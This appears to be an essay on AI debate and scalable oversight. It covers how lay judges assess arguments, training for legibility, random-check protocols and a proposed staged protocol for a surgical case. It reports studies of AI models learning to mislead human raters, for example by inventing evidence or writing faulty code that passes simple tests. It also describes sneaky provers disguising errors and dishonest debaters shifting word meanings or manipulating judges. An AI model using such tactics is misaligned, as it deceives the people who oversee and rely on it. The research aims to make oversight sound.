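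The effect seems to depend on what readers already believe. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) studied 43 students who were convinced that people cause climate change. Each student read four short texts, two blaming human activity and two blaming natural causes. In each pair, one text used many technical terms and the other replaced them with familiar words. The first two rows of the table give average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

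| | Agrees with reader, easy | Agrees with reader, difficult | Disagrees with reader, easy | Disagrees with reader, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Mentioned how easy or hard the text was when justifying their view | 14% | 35% | 7% | 37% |

Easy wording made the students trust themselves more only when the text agreed with them. Scharrer and her co-authors suggest that both difficult wording and disagreement remind people of their limits. The last row suggests that people notice when a text is hard but are less aware when an easy one has influenced them. A judge who abstains only when confused may therefore fail to notice that a clearly written argument leaves out an essential step.

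Telling people about the problem may not help. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students animated summaries of four psychology studies. Some students heard plain-language summaries and others heard the original scientific abstracts. Those who heard the plain versions rated them more credible (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7) and were more confident that they could evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11). The two groups did not differ significantly in their readiness to make a decision without further information. About half the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it, but it made no detectable difference. A longer lesson with exercises might work better.

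An opponent may reduce a judge's trust in their own judgment more than a warning does. Salzmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which calling a claim controversial made people trust their own judgment less after reading an easy text, although it didn't make them want an expert more. A debate always shows the judge that the claim is disputed, whereas a consultancy may not.

Readers of an easy text may be more confident partly because they have understood more of it. These experiments mostly measured confidence and agreement, and did not show that easy texts led people to more wrong answers, so they give debaters no reason to write obscurely. Scharrer and colleagues are concerned that simple wording does not make the underlying question simple. A layperson could understand every sentence of B's argument about the X-ray and still not know enough to see what is wrong with it.

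### Irrelevant science

Technical language can also make an explanation more appealing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave 81 adults with no training in neuroscience short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good explanation or a circular one. For the curse of knowledge, the circular explanation was, in effect, that people misjudge what others know because they are bad at judging what others know. Some versions added that brain scans showed activity in the frontal lobes, which explained nothing further. The novices found the circular explanations considerably more satisfying with this addition. Students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience made the same mistake, but experts did not.

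Later studies mostly support a weaker version of this result. A 2024 meta-analysis by Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found a small but reliable effect that varied considerably between studies. The effect was stronger for written neuroscience than for pictures of brains. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that people also prefer explanations in other sciences when the explanations mention a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology.

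An added sentence about brain scans can be easy to read and still sound scientific, so this finding need not contradict the easiness effect. In the surgical case, B could say in plain words that inflammation releases chemicals that make tissue swell. This is true but does not show that the surgeon took enough care. The judge might feel that the injury now has a scientific explanation and not notice that B hasn't answered A.

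### The novice and two experts

*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* points out that people who can't judge a claim directly often ask whom to believe instead of what is true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how they could choose well in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice listening to two experts who disagree. Some of the experts' statements are exoteric, meaning the novice can assess them, and others are esoteric, meaning only someone with expert knowledge can. Goldman described five kinds of evidence that might help the novice choose between the experts. The table applies them to two surgeons, and then to two copies of one AI model in a debate.

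| Evidence | Two surgeons | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One may answer objections better | One may answer objections better, but training teaches both to seem to |
| Agreement from other experts | Useful if they reached their views independently | More copies will repeat many of the same mistakes |
| Other people's assessments of the experts, including credentials | May differ | The same |
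| Interests and biases | One may work for the hospital | Both gain from winning |
| Track records | May differ | The same overall |

The novice has only the arguments to tell the two copies apart. Goldman thought a novice might learn something from the arguments even without understanding every step. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other ignores them, the first is more likely to be right. But a novice may not be able to tell a rebuttal from a confident change of subject. Goldman also warned that a quick, smooth reply may reflect skill at debating more than knowledge. This is a serious problem when the debaters are AIs, which can reply fluently to almost any objection.

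Agreement from more people adds no evidence for a claim if they haven't thought about it independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Asking a thousand more copies of the debating model has the same weakness, as does asking a jury whose members share a misconception.

Credentials can help a judge decide whether to use a model. If the model scores well on surgical exams, two copies of it debating each other probably both know a lot about surgery. But the score can't show which copy is right, because the experimenters told one of them to defend the wrong answer. The judge needs to understand that this instruction can make the copies disagree even if neither is incompetent. According to *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, surveys find that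 people with less education are more likely to blame scientific disagreements on incompetent experts.

Track records are more promising if researchers keep them for each kind of claim instead of for each debater. Goldman pointed out that a novice who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether one happens on the predicted day. Similarly, researchers could run programs to check how often a debater's claims about the programs' output are true. If the debater is nearly always right about output but often wrong about efficiency, a judge should trust its claims about output more. This is harder in the surgical case, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the surgeon had taken an X-ray.

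AISI asks whether interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could reveal signs of trustworthiness in fields where the judge is not an expert. This kind of evidence isn't available for human experts. Two copies of a model with the same credentials may work differently inside when one is lying. A judge who relied on such a tool would have to trust whoever built and tested it.

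### Training a model to convince or to be checked

Training can make surface cues less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People approved incorrect answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programs. Without being instructed to deceive anyone, the trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

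In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried to train for legibility, meaning solutions that are easy to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model acted both as a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a sneaky prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same method can therefore produce clearer solutions or better-disguised mistakes, depending on what it rewards. The helpful prover was also less accurate than it could have been if trained on correctness alone.

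Both experiments used models that are long out of date, but later work has found similar problems. In a 2026 study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a solver learned to manipulate an AI judge unless a critic opposed it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which AI explanations helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. It also describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 project that trains a model to convince a fixed checking program that people have specified in advance. The program checks every answer and should have only a small probability of accepting a false one, whichever model produced it. This is safer than training a model to convince a verifier that can itself learn to judge badly, but it requires that someone can write the program.

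*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also reports simulations of a weak verifier facing questions too hard for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, challenged the answers before accepting or rejecting them. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without change, and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The last difference could be chance, but Haiku's acceptance was clearly no longer a useful sign that an answer was correct. The paper suggests that Haiku may have challenged only the claims it partly understood, which would have left the parts it didn't understand at all unchecked.

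### Questioning a single adviser

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) mainly proposes that a person accept a claim only after enough checks have passed. The decision doesn't depend on whether the person feels they have understood the AI system's reasoning, or on whether the explanation describes how the system really found the answer.

Suppose an AI system says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before asking it anything, the organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two places at once. The organiser then picks requirements at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. The organiser can also ask for clarification, but the answers don't count as evidence.

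If there are J requirements and at least one is false, a random check will pick a false one with probability at least 1/J. People also make mistakes, so let c be the probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. The probability that a bad schedule passes one check is then at most:

q = 1 − c / J

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q. The organiser accepts the schedule when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of approving a bad schedule. For δ = 5%, the evidence has to reach 20. The chance of approving a bad schedule stays within δ even if the system adapts its answers to trick the organiser. If time runs out first, the organiser rejects the schedule by default. This rejection means only that nobody has shown the schedule to be sound, so the organiser in effect abstains without having to notice any confusion.

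Random checking can require an impractical number of checks. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 random checks, whereas checking the whole list would take only 100. Random checks save work only if every bad schedule breaks many requirements. If each one broke at least 20 of the 100, 16 checks would be enough.

The organiser's mistakes can also cause a good schedule to fail. If the organiser performs each of 16 checks correctly 90% of the time, the method guarantees only a 19% chance of accepting a good schedule, even if the system always gives adequate answers. If the organiser is right 99% of the time, 14 checks are enough and the guarantee rises to 87%. So the checks have to be very easy for the organiser.

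Some checks are easy even when the full calculation is hard. To test the claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results agree. This takes much less arithmetic than finding the product, and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. In the paper's example, five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%. The limit is 6.2% for a person who does the whole multiplication, because they are more likely to make a mistake. These figures are based on assumed rates of human error, and the paper did not test the method on people.

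In the surgical case, a layperson could use the method to check whether each statement in a consultant's summary matches the hospital file. But the summary could be accurate and still fail to mention the missing X-ray, which a layperson may not know to put on the list. The method also excludes contested judgments, such as how much inflammation excuses a mistake, because they have no agreed answer.

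Splitting an argument into small steps doesn't always make the steps easy to judge. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020, judges who each saw only one step of an argument caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. We also don't know how well people choose questions when nobody gives them a list. AISI considers this an open problem, along with whether questioning a strong model helps people recognise its mistakes at all.

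### When deferring is reasonable

Someone might reply that judges don't need to understand the argument, since patients usually do better by deferring to a surgeon than by trying to check the surgeon's reasoning. Scharrer and colleagues similarly think that a non-expert should act as a "competent outsider" who finds a suitable expert and relies on that expert's judgment. They worry that easy texts make people rely on experts too little.

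This is a good reply if the cues that a judge relies on correlate with the truth. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions are wrong, and a critic objects to 24 of those 30 and to four of the 70 right ones. A judge who doesn't understand the solutions, but rejects each one the critic objects to, will be right 90 times, compared with 70 for a judge who accepts everything. But if training rewards the critic for winning, it may learn to object to every solution, and the judge who defers to it will then be right only 30 times.

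To show that a cue is reliable, researchers would have to measure how often it accompanies right and wrong answers on questions like those the protocol will be used for, then repeat the measurement after training debaters against judges who rely on the cue. A confident tone would probably fail the second test because a liar can easily adopt one. A counterexample that somebody has run on a computer should do better, since a debater can't make a correct program fail by describing it differently.

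To test whether judges can tell when they have understood an argument, researchers could replace an essential step in some arguments with plausible nonsense and let judges abstain when they don't follow. Judges who can tell should abstain more often on the damaged arguments than on the intact ones. If judges don't abstain more often on the damaged arguments, a protocol would have to test their understanding with questions about the argument instead of asking whether they followed it.

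## In what order should a protocol explain, and who should do it?

Judges often don't notice that they have misunderstood something, so a protocol can't rely on them to ask for help. Someone has to decide what to explain, and when, before the judge goes wrong. Two informal debates in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggest how much these choices can matter.

### Two trial debates

Both debates were about theoretical computer science. Two experts argued, one of them lying, and laypeople judged.

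The earlier debate was about whether two classes, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without making random choices. For BPP, the computer also works in polynomial time, but it may make random choices and has to be right at least two-thirds of the time, so the majority answer from 101 attempts is almost certain to be right. Most experts expect the two classes to be equal. Even if they are, random choices could still turn a slow polynomial-time method into a faster one, though a layperson could easily take equality to mean that random choices never save time.

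The debaters wrote the transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several other laypeople. They hoped to hide tells such as a liar's tone of voice. But the honest debater also couldn't see what the judge was thinking, and so couldn't correct the misunderstanding that led even the layperson in the room to pick the liar.

In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. The debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The liar said a quantum computer needs about N² steps for a circuit with N inputs. The honest debater said it probably needs at least 2ᶜᴺ, where c is a constant between about 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 inputs, N² is 10,000, while 2ᶜᴺ is about a million billion if c is close to 0.5.

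The judge began by asking what satisfiability is, what the two formulas mean and whether the computer has to be fast on every circuit. Later, the judge flagged a step they didn't understand in case it became important. When the argument became too technical, the judge asked the debaters to agree on a piece of evidence or a simple claim that could settle it.

The honest debater then quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. In quantum mechanics, the probability of a state is the square of a number called its amplitude. Suppose two states have amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6, whose squares add up to 1. The liar's method takes a small amount from one amplitude and adds it to the other. If the amount is 0.06, the new amplitudes are 0.74 and 0.66, and their squares add up to about 0.98, which is impossible.

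A layperson can check this with a calculator, but still has to trust the debaters about whether the rule applies. The liar replied that a measurement after each step would correct the total, and the honest debater answered that the contradiction came before the measurement. The honest debater's calculation had a plus sign where the liar's method required a minus. The conclusion still holds despite this error, but lay judges probably didn't notice it. Some may have relied on other cues, such as the liar's reluctance to write the method out in full.

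All the judges picked the honest debater, including those who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell warn against treating the transcript as real data. The two debates were also on different questions, so we can't tell how much the judge's questions helped. But the honest debater did learn from the judge's questions what the judge had not understood, and had no way to learn this in the earlier debate.

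### When the answer key is expert opinion

Nobody had proved an answer to the quantum question, so the "true" side was the one that experts believed. In October 2026, a closely related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It was about 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which each condition in a formula involves three variables. Under the hypothesis, there is some constant c above zero for which every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, explains that OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted this.

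The refutation doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because the debaters had defined satisfiability using circuits. The usual way to turn a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate. A circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates becomes a formula with about 10,100 variables, and a faster way to solve that formula may still be much slower than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Computational Complexity makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem. The new algorithms apply to circuits with only a few gates per input, but the debaters had agreed that the computer must be fast on every circuit.

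The liar's answer is no more plausible than before. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The honest answer would still be false if P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reports that this question was still open on 3 December 2026.

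If the debaters had defined satisfiability as 3-SAT, the honest answer would now be false, since a quantum computer can also run ordinary algorithms. A lay judge could not have known how much the answer depended on the definition.

Experts had similar reasons for believing other conjectures of this kind. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The author believed that no algorithm could be much faster than the known one, partly because many people had tried and failed to find one. The author acknowledged that this was "not mathematical evidence", and the conjecture has since been disproved too. Researchers testing judges should therefore use questions with proven answers where they can.

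### Letting the AI systems try to agree first

A protocol could also have the AI systems try to settle their disagreement before the judge gets involved. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 very hard multiple-choice exam questions from three sets. They chose questions on which two AI consultants disagreed and exactly one was right.

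In each turn, the consultants read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the claim their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker AI judge then reads the transcript and gives a verdict. In the debates used for comparison, the consultants have to keep defending their original answers. In another comparison, the judge reads separate arguments from two consultants who never interact.

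| Consultants | Better consultant alone | Judge with separate arguments | Judge with debate | Judge with disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

The judges contributed very little to these results. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. A judge who always copied the better consultant would have been right slightly more often, but would need to know which consultant that was. But the discussion did help the consultants find the truth. When Jiang and colleagues selected questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

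They also ranked the judges by how well each did without help. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges. For the two stronger groups, debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points. These averages come from only three sets of questions and one pair of consultants, because the judges' abilities differed too little on the questions used with the other pair.

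This resembles expertise reversal, in which detailed guidance helps novices but harms people who already know the subject, but it may have a different cause. Experiments on expertise reversal measure how much people learn from different amounts of guidance. Here, the judges mostly accepted whatever the consultants agreed on, so the weakest judges could have improved without understanding more. Stronger judges may have done worse because they didn't see disagreement they could have learned from. To test for expertise reversal, researchers would have to keep the arguments the same and change only how much help the judge gets in understanding them.

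Accepting an agreed answer also falls short of Bowman's goal in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, which is for the person to understand why the answer is correct and defer very little to the model. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, but a dishonest consultant could refuse to change its answer and wait for the other to give in. The search for the crux is the most useful part of the method for a judge who wants to check the answer, and it could come before a debate.

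### Cross-examination

A debater can mislead a judge even in a narrow dispute by changing what a word means. AISI recounts that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found debaters winning this way in 2020 and proposed cross-examination to prevent it. Their debates were about physics problems that confuse most people, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. A dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one step, and only the ice in the next.

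B can use the same trick in the surgical case with the word "identified". Suppose B argues that the surgeon identified the duct before cutting, and that a surgeon who does so has met the standard of care. The first claim is true only if "identified" means "saw", and the second is plausible only if it means "confirmed with an X-ray", so B can switch meanings depending on which claim A attacks.

With cross-examination, A can question a copy of B saved before A chose which claim to attack. A can ask the copy what "identified" means and show the judge its answer. Because the copy was saved before A's choice, it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If it gives one clear meaning, A can attack the claim that is false under that meaning. If several copies give different meanings, A can show the judge that B is inconsistent.

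In theory, if the debaters are perfect, cross-examination lets a judge limited to polynomial time decide every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, instead of only those in PSPACE. But cross-examination doesn't expose a debater who consistently uses a wrong definition. It could also make an honest debater look inconsistent if the question is so obscure that copies of the debater interpret it differently.

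Barnes and Christiano also noticed that the order of arguments matters. When the dishonest debater went first, it could frame the problem misleadingly and then make claims that were each true. The honest debater then found it hard to explain what was wrong. The researchers therefore had both sides present their arguments at the same time.

Human debaters can't save copies of themselves, so Barnes and Christiano suggested having each debater's teammate wait outside and then answer the same question. They had not tested this. AISI notes that later experiments with human debaters, such as those by Michael and colleagues, did not use cross-examination. It asks researchers to find out whether the benefits of cross-examination can be reproduced.

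### A staged protocol for the surgical case

The protocol below combines published parts, some slightly adapted. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The question is whether the surgeon's failure to take an X-ray makes the injury malpractice. A says it does, and B says it doesn't.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge test | The judge marks which words on a list relate to bile duct surgery or negligence, and whether statements such as "a signed consent form prevents a claim" are true. |
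| 2. Agreed definitions | A and B approve short definitions of "standard of care", "causation" and "identified the duct". |
| 3. Worked example | The judge compares two past cases without an X-ray, only one of which was malpractice, then reads why the courts reached different verdicts. |
| 4. Comprehension questions | The judge answers questions with known answers, such as which duct the surgeon cuts to inject the dye after mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's. |
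| 5. Narrowed dispute | A and B agree that the anatomy was unclear and that the surgeon took no X-ray. They disagree about whether an X-ray would have prevented the severe injury. |
| 6. Judge's questions | The judge asks both sides when an X-ray would have revealed the mistake. Each replies before seeing the other's answer. |
| 7. Verdict or abstention | The judge picks a side and says which claim decided it, or passes the case to a surgeon. |

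The judge takes the knowledge test first because the results affect what they need to read. A nurse who already understands the operation could skip the medical part of the worked example, since unnecessary guidance can make knowledgeable people do worse. A layperson who thinks consent forms prevent claims needs an explanation of why they don't.

It is less clear whether definitions should come before examples. Schwartz and Bransford found that people learn more from an explanation after comparing cases, which suggests showing the two court cases first. But the debate about P and BPP failed because the judge misunderstood the question, and more examples might not have revealed the misunderstanding. The protocol therefore begins with only the definitions the judge needs to understand the question, and gives the detailed explanation after the judge has compared the cases.

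The comprehension questions come before the dispute because a judge who has already read the debate might answer by repeating a debater's words. At least one question should describe a new case and ask which element is missing. For example, if a surgeon makes a careless mistake that does no harm, the judge would have to notice that there is no causation. With four questions of four choices each, a judge who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least three right. A judge who fails could have one more lesson and a new set of questions, then abstain after failing again.

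A judge may also pass the test but be unable to decide the narrowed dispute. If the dispute depends on how inflamed the tissue looks in a photograph, a layperson should abstain. Irving and Askell think inaction is usually a safe fallback because people can delay a decision and gather more information. That is reasonable when people are deciding whether to trust an AI system's advice, but less reasonable when a patient needs immediate treatment.

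### Who should teach the judge?

The debaters know which concepts their arguments require, but each debater benefits if the judge misunderstands those concepts in a way that helps its case. A third AI system could write the lesson instead, with a reward that doesn't depend on the verdict. It should see the results of the judge's knowledge test, because Wittwer and colleagues found that experts explain better when they know what a layperson understands. The debaters should not see the results, since a dishonest debater could use them to find the judge's weaknesses.

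The debaters could still check the lesson before the judge sees it. A and B would each mark sentences they consider false or misleading, and the teacher would then correct each sentence or move the disagreement into the debate. However, a lesson written for one judge may reveal what that judge doesn't know. If it spends three paragraphs on consent forms, a debater might guess that the judge knows little about them. To avoid this, the debaters could check a complete set of lessons, and the teacher could later choose the parts the judge needs.

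AISI asks whether people tend to ignore help from AI assistants or follow it too closely. A teacher makes following too closely more likely if judges come to see it as an authority on the verdict as well as the lesson. The teacher should therefore finish teaching before the dispute begins, and after that answer only questions about the lesson.

### How the protocol could fail

A lesson can favour one side even if every sentence in it is true. Calling the X-ray "available" instead of "recommended" might make skipping it seem less serious. Researchers could test for this by giving the same lesson before two similar cases, only one of which is malpractice. A good lesson should help judges tell the cases apart. If it makes judges more likely to say "malpractice" in both, it is probably biased.

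If debaters can veto parts of the lesson, a dishonest debater who benefits from an ignorant judge could reject every sentence. The protocol could limit the number of objections or use a textbook definition when the two sides can't agree. If too little of the lesson remains, the judge should abstain.

Both sides may also agree on a wrong definition, especially if they are copies of one model, because copies will share many mistakes. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that caused disagreement, and more than a third of the answers their consultants agreed on were wrong. Definitions should be easier to get right than those questions, but agreement is still weak evidence. Someone could check the definitions against sources written before the debate, such as surgical guidelines and court decisions in the surgical case. A new field of research may have no such sources.

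The comprehension test can become useless if the teacher's reward depends on it, because the teacher would learn to prepare judges for the questions instead of the debate. High scores can hide this problem, as they did with Schwartz and Bransford's students. Researchers should keep the questions secret, replace them often, and reward the teacher for how well judges handle new cases. Passing a test may also make judges overconfident, so researchers should also record whether confident judges are more accurate.

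The staged protocol would also take much more of judges' time than debate alone. Irving and Askell wanted each verdict to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes, and thought that training an advanced AI system might require millions of short interactions with people. If the debate took 15 minutes and the earlier stages took 45, a million verdicts would take a million hours, compared with 250,000 hours for the debates alone. If each judge used the same lesson for 20 disputes about bile duct surgery, the total would fall to about 287,500 hours. Abstentions would raise it again, because if judges abstained 30% of the time, researchers would need about 1.43 million attempts to get a million verdicts.

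Some training could help judges across many subjects. Irving and Askell cite evidence that brief training in probability made forecasters more accurate even one to two years later. Judges might also learn once how to look for a missing step, though this would not teach them the facts of a particular subject, such as bile ducts. A judge who can't pass the comprehension test shouldn't spend an hour on the debate, because, as AISI points out, people should ideally decide quickly when a choice is very hard as well as when it is very easy.

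### An experiment on knowledge and order

Researchers could test whether the order of explanation matters by varying it independently of the judge's knowledge. They would first randomly assign laypeople to a course of several days on either bile duct surgery and negligence or an unrelated subject, then test whether the course had worked. Nurses could form a third group with much more medical knowledge, although differences between them and the laypeople might have causes other than medical knowledge.

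The researchers would then randomly assign the judges in each group to one of four conditions:

- They read only the debate.
- They have a short lesson, then read the debate.
- They read the debate, then have the same lesson before giving a verdict.
- They have an unrelated lesson of the same length, then read the debate.

Every judge would read the same debates, with A having the right answer in half of them and B in the other half. The two groups given the relevant lesson would read the same material, so comparing them would show the effect of order. The unrelated lesson would show whether any benefit came just from spending more time. Adding some of the damaged arguments described earlier would show whether judges were checking what they read.

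The three views about judges' knowledge predict different results:

| View | Little knowledge, debate only | Little knowledge, lesson first | More knowledge, debate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges need a minimum of knowledge | Close to 50% right | Still close to 50% | Much better than 50% |
| Structure can replace knowledge | Much better than 50% | No further improvement | About the same as judges with little knowledge |
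| The protocol can teach the judge | Close to 50% right | Much better than 50% | Much better than 50% |

The results might support different views on different questions. Structure might be enough when a debate ends with a calculation, but a dispute about a photograph might require more knowledge than a lesson can provide. Finding that the lesson helps laypeople but makes nurses less accurate would be much stronger evidence of expertise reversal in debate than the results from Jiang and colleagues.

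It is hard to predict whether a lesson would work better before or after the debate. Laypeople who see the debate first may misunderstand it and form a belief that a later lesson doesn't correct. But the debate could also work like Schwartz and Bransford's cases and show judges which differences matter, which would make a later lesson more useful.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 360 independent verdicts in each group. Three levels of knowledge and four conditions make twelve groups, or about 4,300 verdicts in total. They would need about twice as many to detect a ten-point difference between the lesson's effect on laypeople and its effect on nurses.

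Fixed debates are useful for measuring the effect of order, but they can't show how debaters would adapt. The researchers should therefore train debaters against judges who have had the lesson and repeat the experiment. If the lesson no longer helps, the debaters have probably learned to exploit what it leaves out, and the order that worked best with fixed debates might not be safe to use in training.
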